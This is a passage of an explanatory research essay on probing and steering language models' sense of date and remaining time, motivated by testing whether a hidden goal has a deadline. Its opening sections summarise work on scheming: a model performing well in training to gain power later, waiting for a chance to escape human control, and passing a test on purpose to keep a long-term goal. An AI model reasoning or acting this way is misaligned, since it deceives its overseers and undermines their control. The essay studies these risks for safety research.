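# Probing and Steering a Language Model's Sense of Date and Remaining Time

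## What does it mean for a model's goal to have a deadline?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers increasingly use such models as agents, which carry out long tasks by writing code, searching the web or operating a computer. To do this well, an agent needs some idea of the date, how long the task may run, and whether it is too late to start something slow. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, look for this information in the numbers a model computes as it runs, which they call probing. They also change those numbers to see how the model's behavior changes, which they call steering.

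Much of the interest comes from AI safety. If an agent has picked up a goal in training that its developers did not intend, it matters a great deal how far into the future that goal extends. An agent that cares about next year might have reason to wait for a better chance to pursue its goal, while one that cares only about its current task has little reason to wait. Asking the model is unreliable, since a model that hides a goal would presumably also hide how far ahead it extends. One proposal is to change only the model's sense of time in the middle of a task and see whether its plan changes as it would if the goal had a deadline. Nobody appears to have published the full experiment, though researchers have tried several of its parts.

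### Episodes, and goals that outlast them

Developers shape an agent's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, some process gives the attempt a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training scores the model, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user.

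A deadline set at the end of an episode is imprecise, because "episode" can mean two things. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long analysis of whether models might behave well in training for ulterior reasons, distinguishes them. The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developers found natural. The incentivized episode is the period over which an action's consequences can affect how training adjusts the model. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode could be much shorter than six months but not longer, because training cannot respond to anything that happens after it ends.

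The two can also differ in the more worrying direction. Suppose an agent each day either takes 1 point of reward for itself or passes 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. One would expect training to produce a selfish agent. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020), cited by Carlsmith, simple agents did turn selfish under policy gradients, a common family of training algorithms. But under Q-learning, another common method, some settings produced agents that cooperated almost 90% of the time. So one has to examine the algorithm, and preferably run it, before saying how far ahead training pushes an agent to look.

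From here on, "episode" means the incentivized kind. A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes after the episode ends, and training can produce one without ever rewarding it directly. For example, an agent might earn reward for the gold coins it gets within ten minutes. The goals "get as many coins as possible in the next ten minutes" and "get as many coins as possible, ever" can lead to the same behaviour during those ten minutes. When they do, both goals earn the same reward.

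The ten-minute goal is time-indexed, meaning it counts outcomes only up to a date or for a set duration. The other goal is timeless, because it counts outcomes whenever they occur. Whether a goal is time-indexed does not determine whether it extends past the end of the episode. A goal that covers the next six months is time-indexed but extends well past a ten-minute episode. A goal can also be confined to the episode without mentioning time, as when a model cares only whether its answer to a user is honest, not what the answer leads to.

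Scheming, in Carlsmith's sense, means performing well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, for the model itself or for other AIs. It has three prerequisites. The model must understand that it is a model in training and what the training rewards (situational awareness). It must have a beyond-episode goal, because otherwise the strategy has no point. It must also judge that scoring well now will advance that goal by leading to power later.

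A goal that extends beyond the episode may still end too soon to give a model a reason to wait for a chance to escape human control. Suppose the episode lasts ten minutes, the model cares about gold coins over the next six months, and it has no chance of escaping for at least a year. It gains nothing by waiting, because it doesn't care about any coins it could get after escaping. Without the six-month limit, the model can have a reason to wait, provided that its goal would survive further training and the escape is likely enough to succeed. Safety therefore depends on when the deadline falls relative to the model's opportunities, as well as on whether there is one.

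Carlsmith gives reasons both for and against expecting goals to have deadlines by default. Nothing in "solve this maths problem" implies that the answer stops mattering after five minutes, and making a model indifferent to later outcomes seems to take extra work. On the other hand, training lowers the score of any model that does worse in the episode for the sake of later outcomes, such as one that spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. Developers can also create such conflicts on purpose, for example by offering a model some coins now or more coins later, and train it not to wait.

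That remedy works best before the model has situational awareness. A model that understands the test may take the coins now in order to keep its long-term goal. Ordinary training also works against the long-term goal only where that goal conflicts with the reward, which may be rare in the coin example. Carlsmith's overall estimate, which he says came from his gut, was about a 25% chance that a goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better than human model, trained by the standard methods of the time, would perform well in substantial part because it was scheming.

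He also asks for experiments on how far ahead a model's goals extend after training on episodes of different lengths. Some recent tests of scheming instead assign the agent a long-term goal. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies whether a scenario gives the agent an objective beyond the immediate task, along with the pressure on the agent, the strategic hints it receives and the oversight it works under. This is useful for studying what an agent does with an assigned long-term goal, but it leaves open how to find out how far ahead a goal extends when nobody specified it.

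### Why remaining time changes the best action

Reinforcement learning has an exact account of what a deadline does to an agent, and it predates language-model agents. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tasks that really do end at a fixed step T from tasks that go on indefinitely, where developers impose a time limit only to give the agent more varied practice. If the limit is real, an agent at step t should maximise the expected value of this sum:

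G = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t−1) R(T)

R is the reward at each step, and γ is a discount factor, a number of at most 1 that shrinks later rewards. The sum excludes rewards after T. The value of a situation s, meaning the total reward an agent can expect from then on, therefore depends on both s and the number of steps remaining. Pardo and colleagues write this value function as v(s, T − t). An agent that doesn't receive T − t as an input cannot distinguish situations that differ only in the time remaining, even when they call for different actions.

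Their smallest example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where staying put earns nothing. Jumping to B earns 1 point, but the agent can't leave B and loses 1 point for every further step there. The best plan is to stay in A until one step remains, then jump. An agent that knows the remaining time can learn this plan, but without that knowledge it can do no better than stay in A forever.

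A more lifelike example puts the agent in a slow queue of cars, nine slots from its exit. If it stays in the queue, it has a 50% chance of advancing at each step. Overtaking raises that chance to 80% but carries a 10% risk of a collision that ends the run. Whether overtaking is worth the risk depends on the distance to the exit and the time left, and agents that received the remaining time learned to adapt to both. In a third case, a simulated hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained some distance, but the robot would have fallen had the simulation continued. *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Reinke, 2020) presents agents that adjust to a new time limit without further training.

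In a simpler task, an agent has two options. "Collect" earns 1 point per step. "Build" earns nothing for the first 3 steps, during setup, and 2 points per step after that. With h steps left, collecting earns h points, and building earns 2(h − 3), or nothing if h is 3 or less. Building is better when 2(h − 3) > h, which simplifies to h > 6.

| Steps left (h) | Collect | Build | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
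| 3 | 3 | 0 | Collect |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | Build |
| 12 | 12 | 18 | Build |

Without a deadline, the builder leads by n − 6 points after n steps, so it is behind until step 6, when the scores are equal, and its lead then grows without limit. An agent whose goal has no deadline, and which expects to go on acting, should always build.

The agent's choice depends on whether it "expects to go on acting". If it believes that somebody will switch it off in five steps, and the structure yields anything only while the agent is running, it should collect even though its goal has no deadline. The limit comes from how long the agent expects to run, but its behaviour looks the same as it would with a five-step goal.

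Impatience can also look like a deadline. With a discount factor γ and no end, collecting is worth 1/(1 − γ) and building is worth 2γ³/(1 − γ), so building is better only if γ³ exceeds one half, which means γ above roughly 0.79. An agent with γ = 0.7 would collect forever. We can tell that an agent has a deadline if it builds when it thinks plenty of time remains and collects when it thinks little remains.

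The point at which an agent should switch also moves once it has started building. An agent that has already completed one step of building needs only two more before the payoff starts, so finishing is worth 2(h − 2) and beats collecting whenever h exceeds 4. With five steps left, this agent should keep building, although one that hasn't started should collect. Experiments that change an agent's sense of time halfway through a task have to allow for this.

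Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, apply the same logic to language models. They use "time horizon" for the future moment at which an agent evaluates outcomes against its objective, and they call it incoherent to choose an action that cannot have any effect by then. Starting to build with three steps left is incoherent in this sense. Similarly, an investor who needs the money within three years is better off with $20,000 in six months than $100,000 in ten years, however patient the investor may be.

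### Reading and changing what a model computes

The reinforcement learning researchers didn't need to look inside the agent, because they gave it the remaining time as a number. Language models usually have to infer the time from a prompt, from what they learned in training, or from how much they have already written. To find out what a model has inferred, researchers examine its activations.

An activation is the vector (list of numbers) that a model computes at a given layer and token. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running vector at every token. That running vector is the residual stream. If x is its value on entering a layer, then in simplified form

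x on leaving the layer = x + what attention adds + what the feed-forward network adds

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, so *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats the stream as a sum of contributions from all the earlier parts of the model. A researcher can look for a quantity in that sum, remove part of the sum, or add to it.

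A linear probe does the looking. The researcher collects activations from many texts whose year, for instance, is known, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

predicted year = w · x + b

comes as close as possible to the true year. (The dot means: multiply each number in x by its own weight and add up the results.) The model itself stays frozen throughout. The usual score for such a probe is R², the share of the variation in the true years that its predictions account for, where 1 is perfect. A high score on new texts shows that the year can be recovered from x by simple arithmetic. It does not show that the model does anything with it, a gap that Zhang and colleagues stress.

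Ablation takes a piece out. The bluntest version sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, which wipes out whatever it had to contribute on this occasion. A finer version removes one direction from the activation. For a direction u of length 1,

x becomes x − (x · u)u

which leaves everything at right angles to u untouched. If the model's answers about time fall apart afterwards, while its other answers hold up, then it was probably relying on what the researcher removed.

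Steering adds a piece. While the model runs, the researcher adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α:

x becomes x + αv

Many papers write steering as h + αv, where h is the activation, not the number of steps left. A common way to compute v, called contrastive activation addition, is to take the average activation over one set of prompts and subtract the average over an opposite set. For remaining time, one set might describe tasks that have just begun and the other tasks that are nearly over. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents steering as one of the most direct ways to test whether a feature influences a model's output or is only correlated with it.

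A weakness of this recipe is that texts about tasks that are nearly over also tend to be about hurry. The difference between the averages may therefore contain both, and a steered model may start to cut corners because the vector made it hasty. Zhang and colleagues list this kind of entanglement among the method's general limitations, but for a test about deadlines it is close to the main difficulty.

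### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

"The model's sense of time" could refer to at least three different things, and an experiment that changes one may not change the others.

A model can process a date in the text without taking it to be the present date. For example, after "In 1960 there", the likely next word is "was", which suggests that the model treats 1960 as past.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, turn that observation into a measurement of the perceived date, the date on which a model's behaviour depends as "now". They feed a model the same phrase with one year after another and compare the probabilities of past-tense verbs (was, were) with those of present and future ones (is, are, will). The first year for which the present and future forms win is the associative current year. They also ask the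 model what year it is, in ten different wordings, and call the average answer the declarative current year. In instruction-trained models both measures tend to land close to the end of the training data. They can nonetheless come apart, because some interventions move the stated year and leave the verb tenses almost where they were. So a perceived date need not be one that the model can report, and there may be more than one of them in the same model.

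Remaining time is the time, steps or tokens left before a task ends. When the deadline is a calendar date, remaining time is the deadline minus the model's perceived date. If an agent's perceived date is 1 December and its report is due on the 15th, it has 14 days left. Shifting its perceived date to the 14th leaves it one day, but changing a year in an archive document it is reading still leaves it 14.

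Many tasks have no calendar deadline, though. Carlsmith points out that the most relevant time for a model in training may be "model time", measured in simulated steps, tokens or passes through the network, and that these need not match calendar time. For example, training may pause for a week, or a user may wait a day before replying. If an agent has learned to finish within 100 clicks and keystrokes, convincing it that the year is 2035 should not change how many it has left.

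A negative result is ambiguous. If a researcher shifts the perceived date by five years and the agent carries on building, its goal may be timeless, or it may end after a set number of steps, which the shift didn't change. The goal may also have a set duration, such as "for the next six months". In that case, if the intervention moves the remembered start along with the present, the time left stays the same. A positive result is ambiguous too, because even an agent with a timeless goal will change its plan if the intervention convinces it that the task, or its own operation, is about to stop.

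### What the proposal has to assume

For their own subject, how a model weighs sooner against later outcomes, Rios-Sialer and colleagues work in a fixed order: they locate the relevant parts of the model, characterize how those parts encode time, and only then steer. The test for deadlines needs a similar order, because if an early assumption fails, an unchanged plan reveals nothing about the goal. There are four assumptions:

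1. The model represents the relevant quantity in its activations. For a goal with a calendar deadline that means the perceived date, and for a task with a budget of steps it means the steps left. A representation of the years mentioned in a text is not enough.
2. The model uses that representation, so that removing or replacing it changes what the model does.
3. An intervention can move the representation by a known amount in a known direction, without also making the model hastier, more cautious or less competent.
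4. The altered sense of time reaches the model's pursuit of its goal. The model has to be weighing outcomes over some stretch of the future in the first place, and it has to revise its plan when that stretch appears to shrink or grow.

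## Can dates be read from a language model's activations?

The dates of people, works and events that a text mentions can be read from a language model's activations, usually with just a linear probe. Most later work follows the approach of Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*.

### Reading a year from a name

They gathered about 97,000 items with known dates: historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each name or headline through Llama-2, Meta's openly available family of models, which have 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and saved the residual stream at the last token in every layer. At the last token of "Dante Alighieri", the model has processed the whole name but no year, so any date in the activation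 must come from training.

Each activation contains between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, which gives a probe plenty of room to fit noise. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore used ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ (true date − w · x)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. They then scored the probes on items left out of the fitting. These are the R² values 60% of the way through each model's layers:

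| Model | Historical figures (year of death) | Songs, films and books (release) | Headlines (publication) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

Scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The linear probe captured about as much as a small neural network, which never raised these R² values by more than 0.014 and sometimes lowered them. Asking the model for the date first also made little difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores.

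R² alone is a poor guide to the size of the errors because it also depends on how widely the dates are spread. If the headlines were spread evenly over their 11 years, an R² of 0.746 would mean a typical error of about 1.6 years. On the same assumption, the best score for songs, films and books would mean a typical error of about 7 years. That is impressive when the input is a name without a date, but it is far too imprecise for judging a deadline two weeks away.

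A probe could also score well even if the model had no timeline. If the model had separate features for "eighteenth century", "nineteenth century" and so on, the regression could give each feature the right number and add them up, so the ordering would come from the probe. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without a whole century of deaths, a decade of releases or a year of headlines, then tested it on the missing block. For each missing item, they measured the share of other items whose predicted dates were closer to its correct date than its own prediction was. A score of 0.5 is chance, and lower is better.

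For the 70B model, this error rose only slightly, from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures, from 0.105 to 0.122 for releases and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. The same test more than doubled the error for world locations. Gurnee and Tegmark still allow that the model might use a hierarchy of overlapping periods that don't line up with centuries or decades.

The probe did worse when a whole type of item, such as books, was left out of training. For songs, films and books, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, although the probe still put the items in roughly the right order. The added error is probably a constant offset, since the different types cluster in different years.

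They also found what they call time neurons, which are single units in a feed-forward network whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. One in layer 19 of the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates, although the model was trained only to predict the next token. Fixing this neuron's value changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book, which was an early hint that the model uses this information.

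### Lines, circles and clusters

A probe for years treats time as a line. That suits years of death but not dates within a year, because 31 December is next to 1 January and a line puts them at opposite ends. Engels and colleagues found that models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. *Shape Happens* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) later introduced supervised multi-dimensional scaling, a method for comparing such shapes.

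The researcher starts by proposing a shape, which fixes how far apart any two dates ought to be. For a circle, number the days of the year from 0 to 1 and let δ be the difference between two of them. The distance is then

d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

When dates are placed around a circle by time of year, the distance between two dates is close to 0 for New Year's Eve and New Year's Day, and close to 2, the full width of the circle, for dates six months apart. The method fits a linear projection of the activations into three dimensions to reproduce these distances, then measures the mismatch on new examples. Repeating this for lines, half circles, clusters and other candidates shows which shape fits best.

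The prompts describe three people doing something at different times and end with an unfinished sentence, such as "The first person that took a bus was". At the end of the prompt, the activations for dates within a year fitted a circle. When the unfinished sentence was instead about who was born in a particular season, the activations for the same kind of dates formed clusters, so the arrangement depends on the question as well as the date. Activations for durations and frequencies fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, where the steps from days to weeks, weeks to months and months to years were all about the same size.

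I wouldn't put much weight on any single best-fitting shape, since several often fit almost equally well. The model may hold more than one usable arrangement, as Tiblias and colleagues suggest, or the measure may be too blunt to separate them. The shapes fitted badly when the labels were shuffled, so the method doesn't find shapes in everything. The published version, *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026), is stricter. It repeats the comparison over many splits of the data and prefers a shape only if it scores significantly better than every alternative. Both versions report that adding noise to the fitted directions harms the model's answers, which bears on whether the model uses them.

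The circle has a practical consequence for anyone building a probe. Let θ be the angle that stands for day d of a 365-day year:

θ = 2πd / 365

If the days of the year lie on a perfect circle, the activation contains cos θ and sin θ, and a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the two plus a constant. Any such sum rises for half the year and falls for the other half, so it takes almost every value on two different days. For example, the sine is about 0.49 on 30 January and again around 1 June. If the days are evenly spread, the best linear prediction of d has an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61, even though the activation determines the day exactly.

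The remedy is to fit two linear probes, one for sin θ and one for cos θ. The cosine is about +0.87 on 30 January and −0.87 around 1 June, so the two probes together can distinguish these dates. The researcher then recovers θ from the two values and converts it to a day. The year needs a separate probe because θ repeats every year.

In principle, the shape of the representation also matters for steering. If dates lie on a circle, moving a date forward two weeks means rotating the activation by about 14 degrees, and adding one fixed vector can't do that from every starting date. If remaining time lies on a logarithmic line, adding a vector that turns two days into four would also turn two months into four. A researcher who wants to subtract ten days from a model's sense of remaining time would need to know which of these arrangements applies, if either does.

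### Distance from a reference year

Years might also be spaced unevenly, with more room for those near the present. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, tested this by asking 12 models to rate how similar two years are, from 0 to 1, for every pair between 1525 and 2524. That makes a million ratings per model. They compared the ratings with three kinds of distance: the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers, the number of digits one would have to change to turn one year into the other, and a logarithmic distance measured from a reference year R. For years i and j on the same side of R, the last of these is

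d = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |

and for years on opposite sides the two logarithms are added. With R at 2025, the years 2005 and 2015 are 0.69 apart (using natural logarithms), while 1525 and 1535 are only 0.02 apart. A decade near the reference year therefore counts about 34 times as much as one five centuries earlier.

In most of the models, this distance predicted the ratings best. When the prompt called the same figures "numbers" instead of "years", plain logarithmic distance usually predicted them best, so how models handle four-digit numbers doesn't fully explain the effect. The effect was clearer in larger models.

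Li and colleagues chose 2025 as the reference year themselves, so its use doesn't show that these models take the year to be 2025. They didn't fit R because they thought that would mix the reference year up with other things that affect the ratings. Over a range of a thousand years, the exact choice makes little difference to most pairs. For example, the distance between 1700 and 1800 is 0.37 with a reference year of 2025 and 0.38 with 2015. When they looked for the years that each model distinguished most sharply, they got 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. They warn that other influences affect these estimates too. The evidence supports a reference point somewhere in the recent past, in some models.

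They also trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the rating prompt. In the Qwen models, the plain logarithmic distance was easiest to read in early layers, and the distance defined relative to 2025 was easiest to read in later ones. In the larger Llama models, the two were about equally readable. The probes predict the distance between the two years in the prompt, so they don't give the current year either.

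A language model could also pick up this spacing from how much people have written about each year, without treating any particular year as "now". Li and colleagues provide some of the evidence for this explanation. In three embedding models, which turn text into vectors for comparing meanings, they found that years in the distant past and future were bunched together. Future years were especially alike, probably because few texts describe anything happening in them.

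### Dates that arrive in pieces

A probe can look for the date associated with a name at the name's last token. Written dates are harder to probe because the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, often ignores the boundaries between day, month and year. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of 10271606, meaning 27 October 1606, which Llama 3's tokeniser cuts into 102, 716 and 06. No single token contains the whole year, so the model has to reassemble the date in its layers before a probe can find it.

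To see where this happens, they gave four Qwen2.5 models pairs of dates in different formats and trained probes at each layer to tell whether the two dates were the same. For dates from 1600 to 2010, probes first reached 80% accuracy at layer 12 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, layer 15 in the 1.5B, layer 8 in the 3B and layer 4 in the 7B. They conclude that larger models assemble dates in earlier layers.

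Their results for 2010 to 2025 don't fit that conclusion very well. For those dates, the 0.5B model never reached 80%, and the other three reached it at layers 16, 21 and 17, all a little under two thirds of the way through. So I think the claim holds for the older dates and for dates after 2025, where the layers were exactly the same as for the older dates, but not for the dates around the present that matter most to an agent.

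They also tried to trace the order in which the model combines the pieces of a date. When Llama 3 was asked whether 03122025 is a valid date, the highest-scoring path ran through the fragments 25, 220 and 031 before reaching "yes". Across 100 dates in six formats, the order varied with the format and usually differed from year, month, day. But the method ranks possible paths with a scoring formula that the authors designed and, as they acknowledge, did not validate. It is safer to conclude that a probe in an early layer, or on the wrong token, may miss a date that the model assembles later.

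In a follow-up, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models whose dates are easier to recover with linear probes also reason better about dates. They wrote 15,000 questions on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, in five languages, and measured how well the probes could recover days, months and years from each model. Across models, the correlation between the probes' R² and accuracy on the questions was 0.77 in English, 0.75 in Chinese, 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. The year was generally the most informative part of the date.

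Bhatia and colleagues then fitted a regression to 285,000 answers from 19 models. Probe R² was the stronger predictor of a correct answer in English, Chinese and German, which have plentiful training text, while how badly the tokeniser had broken up the date was the stronger predictor in Arabic and Hausa. As they acknowledge, two languages are weak evidence for a claim about all languages with little training text. They also describe the result as correlational. A better-trained model may represent dates more neatly and answer more accurately without the first causing the second, though the regression allows for differences in the models' overall accuracy.

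### Recently learned, or recently happened?

Activations also carry information about the order in which a model learned facts, separate from calendar dates. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about 16,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with random strings so that the model couldn't draw on what it already knew. They then asked about the strings in new wording and averaged the activations for each set. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

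A linear probe distinguished people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people it had not been trained on. The sets were otherwise similar, so the probe is very unlikely to have succeeded by reading dates of birth.

Training again on an earlier set moved that set to the "most recent" end of the line, which suggests that the direction tracks the latest exposure rather than the first. But recency is only an approximate description of what the probe finds. Training longer on one set also moved it towards the recent end, and after 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe was still about 63% accurate, where chance is 50%, even though the model had seen every set equally recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that neither the size of the activations nor the model's confidence explained most of the signal.

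The order in which a model learned about events could easily be mistaken for a date signal. Suppose a developer trains a model on text up to 2024 and later updates it with news from 2025. The events of 2025 are then both the most recent and the last the model learned about. A probe trained to separate them from the events of 2015 might be relying on either difference, and its accuracy wouldn't show which. The probe could also be relying on how much text the model has seen about each year, since people have had longer to write about 2015.

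I doubt that training order explains the results for historical figures, because developers don't normally train models on three thousand years of history in order. It is more likely to affect the results for recent news. One could test for this by teaching a model invented events out of chronological order, with some events of 1850 last and some events of 2025 first. A probe for calendar dates should still place those 1850 events in 1850. If it places them near the present, it is at least partly detecting training order.

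### The date of the thing mentioned

Even a probe that passed this test would mostly measure the date of whatever the text mentions, not the model's perceived current date. The correct output for the name Cleopatra is 30 BC, regardless of the perceived current date.

These studies provide even less evidence that remaining time can be read from activations. The closest result is the logarithmic line for durations, but those were the lengths of things like a workshop in a story, not the time left for the model's own task. To find the perceived date, a researcher would have to keep the documents and the dates in them the same, vary only the model's evidence about the present, and check that the probe's reading changes with that evidence.

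## Does the model use the date information that a probe finds?

A probe can recover a date from information that the model never uses. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first tracks the date exactly and the second tracks it with some noise, but the later layers use only the second. A linear probe will put nearly all its weight on the first number, because that gives the best predictions, and its R² will be close to 1. Setting the first number to zero leaves the model's answers unchanged, while setting the second to zero makes them inaccurate.

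This worry predates the work on dates. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) traces it to Hewitt and Liang, who showed in 2019 that a flexible enough probe can learn to predict random labels. Researchers can check for this with a control task, in which they train the same probe on random labels to see how much of its score comes from memorising. The probe in the example above would pass this check because its number does track the date. To test whether a model uses the information a probe relies on, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021, which erases that information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

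### Counting the days between two dates

Fadnavis and colleagues applied the erasing approach to dates in a preprint from May 2026. They gave language models questions whose answer is the number of days between two dates. For 5 March to 10 June, for example, the answer is 97. Most of their tests used Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters, 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in its residual stream. The model answered 42% of the questions correctly.

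The probe was a ridge regression that predicted the sine and cosine of the day's angle on a circle from activations for every day of the year in ten sentence templates. It did best at layer 1 (counting from 0), with an R² of 0.99.

That is less impressive than it looks, because the date is written in the prompt. Consider a probe that can only tell the twelve months apart, and so predicts the average sine and cosine for each month. If the months were equally long, its R² would be

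(sin 15° / (π/12))² ≈ 0.977

A probe can tell twelve words apart even in an untrained model. Fadnavis and colleagues also probed Pythia 1.4B, whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. Before the first training step, when the model's weights were still random, the probe already had an R² of 0.956, and by the end of training this had risen only to 0.998. Over the same period, a measure of how closely the days formed a circle rose from 0.002 to 0.063, so training did organise the dates, but the probe's score barely reflected the change.

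An untrained network is therefore a useful control for any probe of dates that appear in the text. This problem affects Gurnee and Tegmark's probes less, because they predict dates from names.

### Distributed alignment search

To find the directions that the model does use, Fadnavis and colleagues adapted distributed alignment search (DAS). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, which starts from a guess about what the model computes. The guess might be that it stores the second date somewhere and subtracts the first date from it. A researcher can test a candidate set of directions in three steps:

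1. Run the model on a base question, such as 5 March to 10 June (97 days), and on a source question, such as 5 March to 10 July (127 days).
2. At a chosen layer and token, replace the part of the base activation that lies along the candidate directions with the same part of the source activation.
3. Let the model finish the base question. If those directions hold the second date, it should now answer 127.

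With x for the base activation, x′ for the source activation, and directions u₁ to u_k of length 1 at right angles to each other, the swap is

x becomes x + ((x′ − x) · u₁)u₁ + … + ((x′ − x) · u_k)u_k

This swap is an interchange intervention. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how well the model's answers after such swaps match the guess's predictions. A score of 1 means every swap has the predicted effect.

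There are too many possible directions to try one by one, so DAS starts with arbitrary directions, measures how far the answers are from the predicted ones, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent while the model stays frozen. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a fuller description, in which each variable in the guess gets its own subspace and one more subspace collects whatever doesn't affect the behaviour. The researcher normally has to choose the number of directions, but Boundless DAS, a variant presented in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it.

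Even a perfect score doesn't prove what a subspace represents. The original paper reported perfect matches in two small tasks, one about equality and one about whether one word entails another. In the second task, the subspace that seemed to represent entailment turned out to break down into representations of the individual words.

Fadnavis and colleagues also used gradient descent, but they ablated the part of the activation along the candidate directions instead of swapping it. They searched for the directions whose removal most impaired the model's ability to answer correctly. (Their write-up describes the search as minimising the model's loss in one place and maximising it in another, but only maximising fits the results.) They trained the directions on 232 questions and tested them on 100 others.

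Removing the probe's subspace lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Removing the four directions the search found lowered it from 42% to 0%, while removing four random directions reduced it by an average of 0.04 percentage points.

The pattern held in three other models. Accuracy fell from 44% to 0% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 51% to 0% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.2 points. The pattern also appeared in Gemma 2 2B on single-digit addition, although that test had only 25 questions. The probe had an R² of 1.0 on this task, but removing its directions did not lower accuracy, while removing the DAS directions lowered it from 100% to 32%.

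### What an angle of 88 degrees means

Fadnavis and colleagues rely most on a geometric measurement they call the readout-mediator angle. The readout is the probe's subspace, and the mediator is the subspace found by DAS. Two subspaces can tilt relative to each other in several directions at once, so the measurement is the average of these tilts (the principal angles). An average of 0° means the subspaces coincide, and 90° means every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

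In Gemma 2 2B the angle was 88.3° with two directions in each subspace and 87.9° with four. To judge these figures, one needs to know the angle between two subspaces picked at random. Take a random vector of length 1 in 2,304 dimensions. The squares of its 2,304 components add up to 1, so each is 1/2,304 on average, and a plane captures two of them. The part of the vector lying in the plane therefore has a length of about √(2/2304), or 0.029. That length is also the cosine of the angle between the vector and the plane:

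arccos √(2/2304) ≈ 88.3°

With four directions, the same formula gives 87.6°. The probe's subspace is about as far from the DAS subspace as a random subspace would be.

We can't conclude from the angle that the model doesn't use the probe's directions, because in a space this large almost any two small subspaces are nearly perpendicular, including pairs that the model uses for the same task. In the two-number example, if the later layers add the two numbers together, the model uses both directions even though they are at exactly 90°.

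Fadnavis and colleagues' own measurements show how little the angle reveals:

| Directions removed | Angle to the DAS subspace | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Four at random | about 88° | 0.04 |
| The probe's | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| The four along which the activations vary most | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| The four to which the model's loss is most sensitive | 85.3° | 5 to 6 |
| The four found by DAS | 0° | 42 |

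The directions of greatest variance are only about one degree closer to the DAS subspace than the probe's are, yet removing them nearly halves the model's accuracy. Removing the directions in the row below, which are closer still, lowers accuracy much less. So the evidence that the model doesn't need the probe's directions comes from removing them, not from their angle to the DAS subspace.

Their explanation for the gap is nevertheless sound as far as it goes. A linear probe for a quantity z picks the direction

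u ∝ Σ⁻¹c

where Σ describes how the activations vary together and c how they vary with z. Both depend only on the activations and their labels. How much damage it does to remove a direction depends on the gradient g of the model's output with respect to the activation, and therefore on what the later layers do. If the activations vary equally in every direction, the most damaging one is approximately the u that maximises the average of (u · g)². Nothing forces the two answers to agree. Equally, nothing in the mathematics forbids it, so the question has to be settled by experiment for each model and task.

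### What did the search find?

The 42-point drop is less clear than it first appears, because removing the DAS directions made the model stop giving numbers of days rather than give wrong ones. None of its answers began with anything that could be read as an integer.

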